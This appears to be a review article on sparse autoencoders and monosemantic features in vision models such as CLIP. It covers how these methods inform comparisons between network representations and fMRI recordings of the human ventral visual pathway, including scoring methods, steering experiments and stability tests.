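# Monosemantic features in vision models and their use in comparing AI with the visual brain

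## How vision models are compared with the brain, and why single neurons mislead

Vision models are artificial neural networks that turn an image into numbers, layer by layer, until the last layer produces an output such as the name of an object. Each number in a layer is the activity of one artificial neuron. The brain's visual system also processes an image in stages, and neuroscientists compare the two to learn what each computes. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists among the early work a 2014 study in which Yamins and colleagues found that the middle and late layers of networks trained to classify images lined up with middle and late visual areas in rhesus macaques.

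In this literature, brain-AI alignment is the degree to which a model and a brain represent the same images in similar ways. It is distinct from value alignment, the attempt to build systems that act in line with human values, which Muttenthaler and colleagues discuss under a separate heading. A network that sorts photographs can closely resemble visual cortex without having anything we would call a value. Similar representations are also distinct from similar behaviour. Two vision systems could name every object identically while representing the objects differently, just as quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list using different steps. Researchers would most like to know which features the two systems share. A feature is a property of the input, such as an oriented edge, fur or a human face, that the system's activity represents.

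Most comparisons concern the ventral visual pathway, a chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. It runs from primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex (IT). *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* summarises the physiology: V1 neurons respond to edges of one orientation at one spot in the visual field, V4 contains neurons tuned to the curvature of an object's outline, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes over larger stretches of the image. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, activity at the end of the chain reflects an object's identity despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. In people, the later stages include patches of cortex that respond most to one category. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*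 places the face region on the fusiform gyrus, the word region near the occipitotemporal sulcus and the place region near the parahippocampal gyrus and collateral sulcus. Other patches respond most to bodies, and *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two strips that respond most to food, one on either side of the fusiform face area. Researchers label these patches by comparing their average responses to different categories, so a "face area" also responds, more weakly, to many other things. Researchers still dispute whether the pathway is truly hierarchical beyond its first stages, as *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* emphasises.

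### What electrodes and scanners record

In animals, researchers can insert electrodes into cortex and count the electrical impulses, or spikes, of single neurons. In people, they get to do this mostly during treatment for drug-resistant epilepsy, as Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann (2013) point out in *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*. Most human data therefore come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a patch of cortex become active, the local supply of oxygenated blood usually rises by more than the tissue consumes, and the scanner detects the resulting change in deoxygenated haemoglobin. Researchers usually interpret a stronger signal as more neuronal activity. This assumes that blood flow and metabolism change together in a predictable way, but *BOLD signal changes can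 oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* reports that the signal and metabolism can move in opposite directions.

The scanner delivers one such signal for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a general figure of about a million brain cells per voxel. The sharpest scans use smaller voxels, but a cube 1.8 millimetres on a side still has a volume of nearly six cubic millimetres and holds a great many neurons. The signal combines excitation and inhibition, spikes and weaker voltage changes, and the responses of selective and unselective cells, as *What insights can fMRI offer into the structure and function* explains. If a voxel responds to both faces and food, its average response therefore can't show whether it contains neurons that each respond to both or two neighbouring groups that each prefer one.

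Hundreds of research projects have used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), an fMRI collection that Allen, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues introduced in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (2022). Eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions over a year in a scanner with a very strong magnet (7 tesla). Each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a computer-vision collection with labelled objects. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, and the participant reported whether it had appeared earlier in the experiment. The design called for three viewings of each photograph and for all eight people to see a shared set of 1,000. The rest differed from person to person, for a total of 70,566 distinct images. The repeats let researchers estimate noise, and the large number of images lets them fit models with many parameters. Two features of the design limit what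 researchers can infer. Allen and colleagues chose the eight participants from fourteen candidates for the quality of their scans, so the data are cleaner than fMRI data usually are. The images are also all ordinary photographs, which matters a good deal for the scores.

### From shared images to a score

Muttenthaler and colleagues break a typical comparison into five parts: the images, the two systems, the measurements from each system, an optional transformation of those measurements, and a function that reduces everything to one number. In practice, a researcher shows the same photographs to a person in a scanner and to a network, then records the response of every voxel and the activity of every artificial neuron in one layer. This produces two tables with one row per image. The columns are voxels in one table and artificial neurons in the other, with no predefined match between them.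 Alignment scores differ mainly in how they handle this lack of a match.

An encoding model uses regression to predict brain responses from a network's activity. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, ran the NSD photographs through AlexNet, an image-classification network, and compressed its activity to 250 summary dimensions. For each point on the cortical surface, they found the weighted sum of those dimensions that best reproduced the recorded responses. They then used these weights to predict responses to photographs not used in the fitting, correlated the predictions with the recordings, and squared the correlation to get the share of variance explained. They divided that share by the noise ceiling.

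The division is needed because scans of the brain's response to the same picture vary at random from one viewing to the next. No model can predict this variation, so the repeatable part of the response sets the best score any model could reach. Allen and colleagues estimate that the repeatable part is 36 per cent of the variance for a typical voxel in visual cortex after averaging the three viewings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60. If a model's predictions correlate with such a voxel at 0.45, the model explains about 20 per cent of the total variance, or 56 per cent of the variance that can be explained. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on which of these percentages a paper reports and which voxels it left out. Gifford and colleagues, for example, reasonably dropped measurements with a noise ceiling below 0.3, so their normalised results describe the more reliable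 parts of cortex.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the systems by whether they treat the same pairs of images as alike, so it doesn't need to match columns. With images of a cat, a dog and a car, the researcher calculates how different the two patterns of activity are for each pair, for instance as one minus their correlation. This is done separately for the model and for each brain region. The numbers below are invented.

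| Pair of images | Difference in the model | Difference in region A | Difference in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In both the model and region A, the cat and dog evoke similar patterns, while the car evokes a different one. The columns for the model and region A correlate at 0.95, and this correlation is the RSA score. In region B, the cat's pattern resembles the car's, perhaps because both were orange, and the correlation with the model is −0.75. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but the number of pairs grows quickly as images are added. The 1,000 photographs that NSD was designed to show every participant form 499,500 pairs. Because RSA uses only the differences between images, it can compare very different kinds of measurement. In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to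 compare electrode recordings from monkey IT with fMRI from human IT for the same pictures of common objects, and found that the two were aligned.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a similar method that machine-learning researchers often use to compare one network with another. It takes a table of similarities between images for each system, subtracts the row and column averages to remove what all the images have in common, and measures how closely the two resulting tables match on a scale from 0 to 1.

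### What a high score leaves open

None of these numbers shows which features produced it. Allen and colleagues predicted responses in V1 to V4 from AlexNet, which had been trained to label objects, and from GNet, which they trained from scratch on the brain recordings. With plenty of data from one participant, the two networks predicted about equally well, and a GNet trained on several participants did only modestly better than AlexNet. Even a simple set of oriented-edge filters accounted for a substantial part of the responses. AlexNet and GNet presumably did not learn identical features from such different training material, yet their scores differ little.

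Part of the problem is that features occur together in ordinary photographs. Faces often appear with bodies, and food with plates and tables, so a model that detects plates can predict the activity of a voxel that responds to food. To reduce these correlations, Gifford and colleagues scanned the same eight people while they looked at 284 synthetic images, including noise patterns, spiral gratings, single words and altered scenes. Encoding models fitted to the natural photographs were clearly worse at predicting responses to the synthetic images, which also revealed differences between models that did not appear in a test on other natural photographs.

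RSA also cannot show why two images evoke similar responses. Cat and dog may evoke similar patterns because both have fur, because both have four legs, or because people photograph both on carpets, and the 0.2 in the table would be the same in each case. Allen and colleagues mapped the images by the similarity of the responses they evoked in the front part of ventral temporal cortex, and found clusters with a common content, including one of mostly round edible things. They warned that visual properties typical of a category could produce such clusters without any representation of its meaning. Ruling out such an explanation usually takes another experiment. Jain and colleagues first found their food regions using the NSD photographs, where food tends to be colourful. They then scanned people looking at greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds before concluding that colour and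 context were not the main cause. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that methods like RSA leave open how to establish that two representations capture the same information about the world.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One way to try to settle the matter is to inspect the network's neurons one at a time. This approach has a long history in neuroscience. *Identifying interpretable visual features in artificial and biological neural systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) traces it from Cajal's doctrine of the single neuron to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 report of cells that fire for lines of a particular orientation. According to the account that grew out of those findings, simple features combine into complex ones along the visual pathway until single cells represent a hand or a friend's face. A researcher can easily inspect an artificial neuron by running a large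 set of images through the network and looking at the ones that excite the neuron most.

Those images sometimes have an obvious common theme, but often they do not. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a visual neuron that responds strongly to parts of cats and also to parts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several independent variables. Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity overlap but are not the same, because a cell that responds to a certain shape in a certain place has mixed selectivity, yet its responses are easy to understand.

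A neuron that responds to both cats and cars complicates comparisons with the brain. If an encoding model gives it a large weight in predicting a voxel, that voxel may respond to cats, cars, or both, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. Calling the neuron a "cat detector" because the images that activate it most show cats would hide this ambiguity.

The leading explanation of why training produces such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading the features over overlapping sets of neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons and three kinds of image: cats, horses and cars. With made-up numbers, a cat might drive the first neuron to 1 and leave the second at 0, a horse might do the reverse, and a car might drive both to 0.7. The first neuron then responds to both cats and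 cars, but the joint activity of the two neurons has a separate direction for each kind of image. A picture with both a cat and a horse in it drives the two neurons equally, just as a car does, so the network can confuse the scenes. If such pictures are rare, the network loses little and gains a third feature. The hypothesis therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning that any one image contains only a few of them.

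Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give simple evidence that features combine by addition. They ran pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together through a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The sum of the first two patterns of activity was close to the third. Real photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair of them gave the same result, and over ten further examples the effect was statistically significant in the network's activity but not in the raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample. A more important limitation is that activity would also add in this way in a network with a separate neuron for every feature, so the result doesn't support the further claim that features outnumber neurons. That claim is hard to test directly in a real network because nobody has a complete list of its features to count.

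If the hypothesis is right, low alignment scores are suspect as well as high ones, because two systems could hold the same features but mix them differently across their neurons. When only a few features are active at a time, one can try to recover them from the mixed activity. The methods for doing this descend from a model of V1 that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. Their algorithm learned a set of elements from which it could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. These elements were mostly short oriented edges, much like those V1 neurons respond to. Sparse autoencoders apply the same principle to the inside of a vision model. They are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active units out of a much larger set.

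A result with word vectors gives some idea of what such a rewriting can change. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues recount that in 2012 Murphy and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense way of compressing these vectors. The two predicted people's fMRI responses about equally well, but when people had to make sense of the individual dimensions, precision was 92 per cent for the sparse version and 46 per cent for the dense one.

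## Splitting CLIP's mixed neurons into single-concept features

OpenAI trained CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, together so that a photograph and its caption would produce similar vectors. Many systems that answer questions about pictures now use the image network. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, show that this network has polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate such mixtures, devised a score for how consistently a unit responds to one concept, and checked the score against human judgments. SAEs need only vectors of activity as input, so researchers have also applied them to brain scans.

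### Rebuilding a layer from a few latents

CLIP's image network represents a photograph as a vector of 1,024 numbers at each layer and 768 at its output. Pach and colleagues recorded these vectors for the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and trained SAEs on the vectors alone, without changing CLIP or using the labels.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the layer's activity, v, into a longer list of numbers, z. Each entry in this list, called a latent, is a candidate for a monosemantic feature.

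z = ReLU(E(v − b))

Here b is a learned offset, and each row of the matrix E holds the weights of one latent. To get the latent's value, the encoder takes the dot product of those weights with the activity, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder goes the other way and rebuilds the activity from the latents:

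v̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction in the layer's activity space that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds the results. The dictionary's size is the number of neurons times what Pach and colleagues call the expansion factor. They tried factors from 1 to 64, so their largest dictionary for a layer of 1,024 neurons had 65,536 latents.

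Training adjusts E, D and b to make a loss as small as possible. In the simplest SAE the loss is

L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the latents, and λ sets its weight. The penalty favors describing each image with few latents. Without it, a large dictionary could copy the activity neuron by neuron and leave every mixture intact. Neither term measures whether a latent responds to a single concept, so the method relies on the superposition hypothesis. If the activity for each image is a sum of a few features, a dictionary of those features should describe it accurately with the fewest latents.

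### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows when this works. Suppose two neurons represent three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. Both neurons are mixed because each changes its activity for at least two features. Suppose also that the SAE's dictionary contains these three directions, its encoder uses them as weights, and its offset is zero.

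| Features active at strength 1 | Activity of the two neurons | Dot products | Latents after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the other two dot products are negative, ReLU removes them, and the SAE recovers the feature exactly. When the first two are active together, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's dot product, so the SAE finds the right pair but gives each half its true strength, and the decoder rebuilds only half of the activity. When all three are active, they cancel out and the neurons show no activity.

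Different encoder weights would not solve the problem. For the first latent to stay at 1 when the second or third feature is also active, its weights would need a dot product of zero with both of those features' directions. In a plane, only weights of (0, 0) satisfy this, and a latent with those weights could not respond to any input. A slower algorithm could recover the pair's strengths, because 1, 1 and 0 is the only non-negative solution that uses two features or fewer. Olshausen and Field's model searched for strengths in this way. An SAE instead computes them in a single pass through the encoder, so it depends more on sparsity.

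Features interfere with each other less in real layers than with only two neurons. A space of 1,024 dimensions can hold far more than 1,024 directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and features along these directions hardly interfere. These small effects still add up across all the features in an image, so recovery gets worse as more features are active.

### How to keep most latents off

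The L1 penalty makes latents activate less strongly than they should. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the only active latent has a true strength of 1 and a direction of length 1. If its activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is smallest when z is 0.9, or 10 per cent too low. A feature with a true strength below 0.1 disappears, because an activation of zero then minimises the loss. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) lists this shrinkage as one of two known drawbacks of the penalty, along with dead latents, which never activate for any image.

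A TopK SAE avoids the penalty by keeping the k largest latents for each image at full strength and setting the rest to zero. The number of active latents is fixed in advance, so training only has to reduce the rebuilding error. A fixed number suits some images better than others, since a street scene presumably contains more features than a photograph of an egg. Pach and colleagues used a variant called BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a crowded picture can use more latents than a plain one as long as the average stays at k, which they set to 20.

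TopK also has weaknesses. The choice of k is arbitrary, and Jacquier and colleagues confirm that an SAE adapts to the k it was trained with, so it rebuilds activity less accurately if it keeps more latents afterwards. Latents can also still die. A latent that never ranks among the k largest contributes nothing to the rebuilt activity, so training doesn't change its weights. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild the error the active ones leave. With this term, Jacquier and colleagues found between 0 and 200 dead latents in ordinary TopK dictionaries of 8,192, depending on the vision model, the images and k.

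### A score for monosemanticity

Researchers used to judge latents by looking at the images that activate them most, which is slow for thousands of latents and leaves room for wishful interpretation. Pach and colleagues automated the judgment. They pass a large set of images through a second, independent network and measure how similar each pair of images looks to it. Their main choice was DINOv2, an image network that learned without captions or labels. For one latent, the monosemanticity score (MS) is

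MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ ÷ Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine of the angle between the two images' vectors in the judging network, and it lies between −1 and 1. The value aₙ is the latent's activity for image n, rescaled so that its lowest activity in the set becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The score is thus an average similarity in which a pair counts heavily only if the latent responds strongly to both images.

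Suppose a latent has rescaled activities of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots, 0.2 for a photograph of a ruler, and 0 for everything else. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, and the score is 0.676 ÷ 1.16, or 0.58. If the latent responded to the ruler at full strength, the score would drop to 0.32.

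The definition bases monosemanticity on image similarity as computed by one particular network, which gives latents for specific objects an advantage. A latent for stripes might respond to zebras, deckchairs and football shirts. Although it represents a single concept, it could score badly because the images as wholes have little in common.

### How the latents compare with CLIP's own neurons

Pach and colleagues examined CLIP in five places, and the best original neuron scored 0.01 in each. The best latent of a BatchTopK SAE with no more latents than the layer has neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.73. Sparse rebuilding therefore separates concepts even without a larger dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE scored higher, at 0.82 to 0.86. It is trained to rebuild the activity from the first sixteenth of its latents alone, from successively larger groups, and from the whole dictionary. This encourages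 the early latents to represent broad features and the later ones to represent details. In three other vision models, the best latents scored between 0.59 and 0.83, while the best neurons scored 0.01.

The best latent out of a thousand or more scores far higher than the average one, so its score overstates how selective most latents are. The 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports the averages in its appendices. At CLIP's output, the average Matryoshka latent scored 0.16 in a dictionary with as many latents as neurons. At layer 11, in the middle of the network, average scores never rose above 0.06. The typical latent is more selective than a neuron, but far less selective than a latent that responds only to koalas.

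At CLIP's output, the neurons' scores are also oddly uniform, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. This is more likely a result of the rescaling than a sign that all 768 neurons are equally unselective. A neuron has a positive or negative value for practically every image, so after rescaling practically every image counts, most with a middling weight. The score then ends up close to the average similarity of two random photographs, whatever the neuron's strongest images show. A latent is exactly zero for most images, so those images drop out of the calculation. The comparison does establish that latents are selective, but it is a poor measure of how coherent the neurons' top images are.

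Measuring the similarities with a smaller CLIP network supports this reading. With that network, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the Matryoshka latents averaged between 0.54 and 0.62. The latents still scored higher, but the difference looks less stark. Scores measured with different networks are not comparable, which matters when reading later papers that use the same measure.

#### Larger dictionaries and stricter limits

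SAEs with more latents rebuild CLIP's activity better. For Matryoshka SAEs at CLIP's output, the share of variance rebuilt, R², rose from 66.8 per cent at an expansion factor of 1 to 78.2 per cent at 64. The average monosemanticity score rose to 0.23 at a factor of 4, then fell to 0.13 at 64. The largest dictionary still contains the most latents above any given score, because it has so many more of them. Its best latent scored a perfect 1.00, but even a latent that responds to one pair of near-duplicate photographs could do that, because a latent can only score 1.00 if the images that activate it have virtually identical vectors in the judging network.

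Pach and colleagues tested whether the latents in a dictionary of 12,288 were copies of each other by comparing the sixteen images that activated each latent most strongly. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs of latents shared any of these images.

The limit K has a stronger effect than dictionary size, and it pulls the two goals in opposite directions:

| Latents kept per image (K) | Variance rebuilt (R²) | Average monosemanticity score |
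|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The preprint labels these figures as results for an expansion factor of 16, but the row for K = 20 matches its figures elsewhere for a factor of 1. Jacquier and colleagues found the same trade-off in CLIP with 8,192 latents. As they raised k from 32 to 128, R² rose from 0.775 to 0.873 and the average score fell from 0.498 to 0.424. Their scores are higher because they used CLIP itself as the judge. In an image network trained on labels instead of captions, the average score fell by more than half, from 0.346 to 0.155.

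Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise, which limits comparisons with the brain. If an SAE fails to reconstruct a third of the variance in a layer, its latents lack whatever that third contains, which may include something a voxel responds to.

#### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues asked 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare pairs of units. Participants saw the sixteen images that most activated each unit and chose the set whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority decided. The units came from CLIP's output layer and from SAEs trained on CLIP and on another vision-language model, SigLIP.

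The majority agreed with the score in 82.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 56.6 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score is therefore good for distinguishing a clean latent from a messy one but poor for ranking latents of similar quality. The researchers chose the pairs so that large and small differences were about equally common. Most latents have low scores, so small differences would be more common in randomly chosen pairs, and agreement would presumably be lower. Participants saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly, so their answers don't show whether a latent responds to the same concept when it is weakly active.

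### Changing what a language model sees

A latent with coherent top images could still have no effect on what the network does. One way to test this is to change the latent's value and see what happens. Pach and colleagues did this in LLaVA, where CLIP's image network passes its vectors to a language model that answers in text. They inserted an SAE between the two, set one latent to a chosen value at every position in the image, and used the SAE's decoder to rebuild the vectors for the language model. They did not change the language model or the written prompt.

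In one test, researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a latent whose most strongly activating images showed pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then was only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. When they set the knife latent to a sufficiently negative value, LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board, strawberries and knives without mentioning the knives.

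In a systematic test, they compared 100 latents with a standard technique, difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activity for images without a concept from the average for images with it, and uses the result as the direction to push in. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers.

| Outcome, share of answers | SAE latent | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting: concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
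| Inserting: answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Inserting: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressing: concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppressing: unrelated concept survived | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppressing: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The latents were no better than the simpler technique at producing or removing a concept, but they disturbed everything else less, as one would expect of directions with fewer concepts mixed into them. Even so, most insertions either failed to produce the concept or disturbed something else. Pach and colleagues acknowledge that some latents had no clear effect and that others were less precise than their top images suggested. A latent for golden retrievers, for example, could make LLaVA talk about dogs of any kind. The researchers suspect that the language model may lack CLIP's fine distinctions. Top images alone are weak evidence of what a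 latent does, though these failures don't prove that the latents are wrong. SAE features have fared worse in some of the stricter checks that others have since devised.

### Rewarding single concepts during training

The SAEs described so far are monosemantic only as a by-product of sparsity. Jacquier and colleagues tried to get more out of sparsity by adding a penalty to TopK that avoids shrinking active latents or creating many dead ones. For each image, the penalty applies only to latents outside the top k, and it excludes latents that weren't in the top k for any image in the batch. Without this exclusion, the number of dead latents in one CLIP dictionary of 8,192 rose from 40 to 2,514. With both restrictions, the average score rose in every configuration, for example from 0.386 to 0.424 for CLIP with k = 64, and R² barely changed.

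*MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct route of making the monosemanticity score part of the training objective. The score was slow to compute because it compares every image with every other, so doubling the number of images quadruples the work. *MonoLoss* avoids this with school algebra. The square of a sum contains each pairwise product twice, plus the square of each term. To get the sum over pairs, it is therefore enough to square the total, subtract the individual squares and halve the result. In the parrot example, the activities of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 2, whose square is 4. Subtracting 1.68 for the individual squares and halving gives 1.16, the same denominator as before. The numerator works the same way after multiplying each image's vector by the latent's activity for that image and adding up the vectors.

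This gives exactly the original score with a single pass through the images. For 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds where the pairwise version took 25 minutes. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues could then compute the score for every batch during training and add the following term to the SAE's usual loss, with a weight that they could adjust:

MonoLoss = 1 − (average MS of the latents active in the batch)

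It lengthened a pass through the training data by about 4 per cent, from 6.81 to 7.08 seconds.

They tested the term with four types of SAE on three vision models. For a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, the average score rose from 0.361 to 0.514, and R² fell by less than one percentage point. On an image network trained with labels, the score rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but R² also fell the most on this network. The oldest type of SAE, which uses a plain L1 penalty, benefited least. It lost the most reconstruction accuracy, and in one case its score fell slightly.

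A higher score is weak evidence here, because the training optimised that score. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues therefore also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most frequent ImageNet class. Purity rose in all twelve combinations of model and SAE. With BatchTopK, it rose from 0.144 to 0.462 on CLIP, from 0.233 to 0.326 on SigLIP2, and from 0.152 to 0.723 on the network trained with labels. Example images suggest that the gain comes from latents staying on one concept even when they activate weakly. One ordinary latent had operating theatres among its strongest images but shoes and football among its weaker ones. The latent of the same rank in the MonoLoss dictionary responded to cats at every level of activity.

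Purity is also biased, because it favors latents that coincide with one of ImageNet's thousand labels. A latent for grass or fur spans many classes, so it will look impure however consistent it is. A more basic concern for comparisons with the brain is that MonoLoss trains the dictionary to treat images as alike when an artificial network places them close together. The resulting features partly reflect that network, and so does any match or mismatch with cortex. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues note that the score depends on the quality of the embeddings behind it, and they suggest averaging over several networks.

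They also used the term while fine-tuning whole vision models for classification. When they applied it directly to the last layer, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images, so they added an extra layer and applied it there. With the best of four weights for the term, the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, rose from 80.34 to 80.93 per cent. With the other three, accuracy fell slightly below 80.34 per cent. The gain is small and depends on the choice of weight, though the term increased training time by less than 1 per cent.

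### Training networks whose neurons need no splitting

An SAE leaves the network unchanged and re-expresses its activations as separate features. Researchers could instead try to train a network whose own neurons are monosemantic, so they wouldn't have to ask how faithfully an SAE represents it. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Jermyn and colleagues did this in toy models, where adding neurons to each layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation. The survey describes an unresolved dispute about whether monosemanticity is desirable. Wang and colleagues found that models perform better with less of it, whereas Yan and colleagues found that it correlates positively with a model's capacity.

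In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) object to SAEs because the data do not determine a unique dictionary and because an SAE can only find features that correspond to a single direction. They look to biology for a solution. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which sends an error signal from the output back through every layer. The brain probably has no such global signal, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the local learning rules of biological circuits help to make neurons selective.

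Tang and colleagues built on the forward-forward algorithm that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, in which each layer learns without a signal from the layers above. Their version assigns each group of neurons to one broad category, such as dogs. During training, a group receives pairs of images added together. The layer adjusts its weights to increase the group's average squared activity if both images come from the group's category, and to reduce it if one comes from another category. Tang and colleagues expected neurons assigned to one category to learn the finer distinctions within it.

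They trained a three-layer module of this kind on vectors from CLIP. To evaluate it, they had GPT-5.4-mini describe the twenty images that most activated a neuron and propose a one-sentence explanation. Two language models then judged whether the explanation applied to each image, and it did in 82.9 per cent of cases according to one and 82.4 per cent according to the other. Neurons in later layers also seemed more abstract. One in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to chains, padlocks and necklaces, and one in the third to pictures with water in the background.

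These percentages are hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues tested only neurons they preselected for having similar top images, and they didn't run CLIP's own neurons or SAE latents through the same procedure. SAE latents preselected in the same way might have done just as well. The groups also depend on category labels, which an SAE doesn't need. The evidence for increasing abstraction consists of examples.

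The module sits on top of CLIP and leaves CLIP's own neurons as mixed as before. Tang and colleagues also trained complete networks with their algorithm, but reported only the networks' classification accuracy. This was the best among forward-forward methods but well below that of backpropagation, at 75.8 against 87.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 68.4 against 91.7 per cent on STL-10 (a similar collection with larger pictures). It is unknown whether the neurons in these networks are monosemantic.

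Another idea from biology has been tested more clearly, with a negative result. Neighbouring cells in visual cortex tend to have similar preferences. Khosla and colleagues imitated this by penalising differences between the weights of neighbouring artificial neurons during training, and found that it made networks more similar to the brain. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether the penalty also makes neurons purer. They trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes and measured how unevenly each neuron's activity was spread over the classes, from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for a single class. The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, a difference easily explained by chance.

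The penalty did change how neurons work together. For each class, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 most active neurons and copied their activity from an image of that class into an image of another class. In networks with the strongest penalty, this changed the output 2.79 times as much as copying 16 random neurons, compared with 1.68 times in ordinary networks. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent. Because their measure of purity relies on class labels, it could have missed neurons that became more selective for a texture or an object part. They did not compare their networks with brain recordings, but if Khosla and colleagues' result also holds for these networks, a network can become more brain-like without its neurons becoming easier to interpret.

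## Testing whether the recovered features are real

A latent can have coherent top images and still be a poor basis for a comparison with the brain. It may disappear when researchers retrain the SAE. It may respond to tennis courts even though its top images suggest that it responds to balls. Changing its value may have no clear effect, as with some of Pach and colleagues' latents. Or it may represent only a fragment of a concept that varies continuously. Researchers have devised tests for all four problems, some of them on language models, where SAEs have been used for longer.

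### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If its latents were the network's true features, changing the seed should hardly change them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in the same order, changing only the seed.

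The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, using the pairing that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the dictionary directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents met this standard, and only 30 per cent did in a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Comparing more SAEs raised the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

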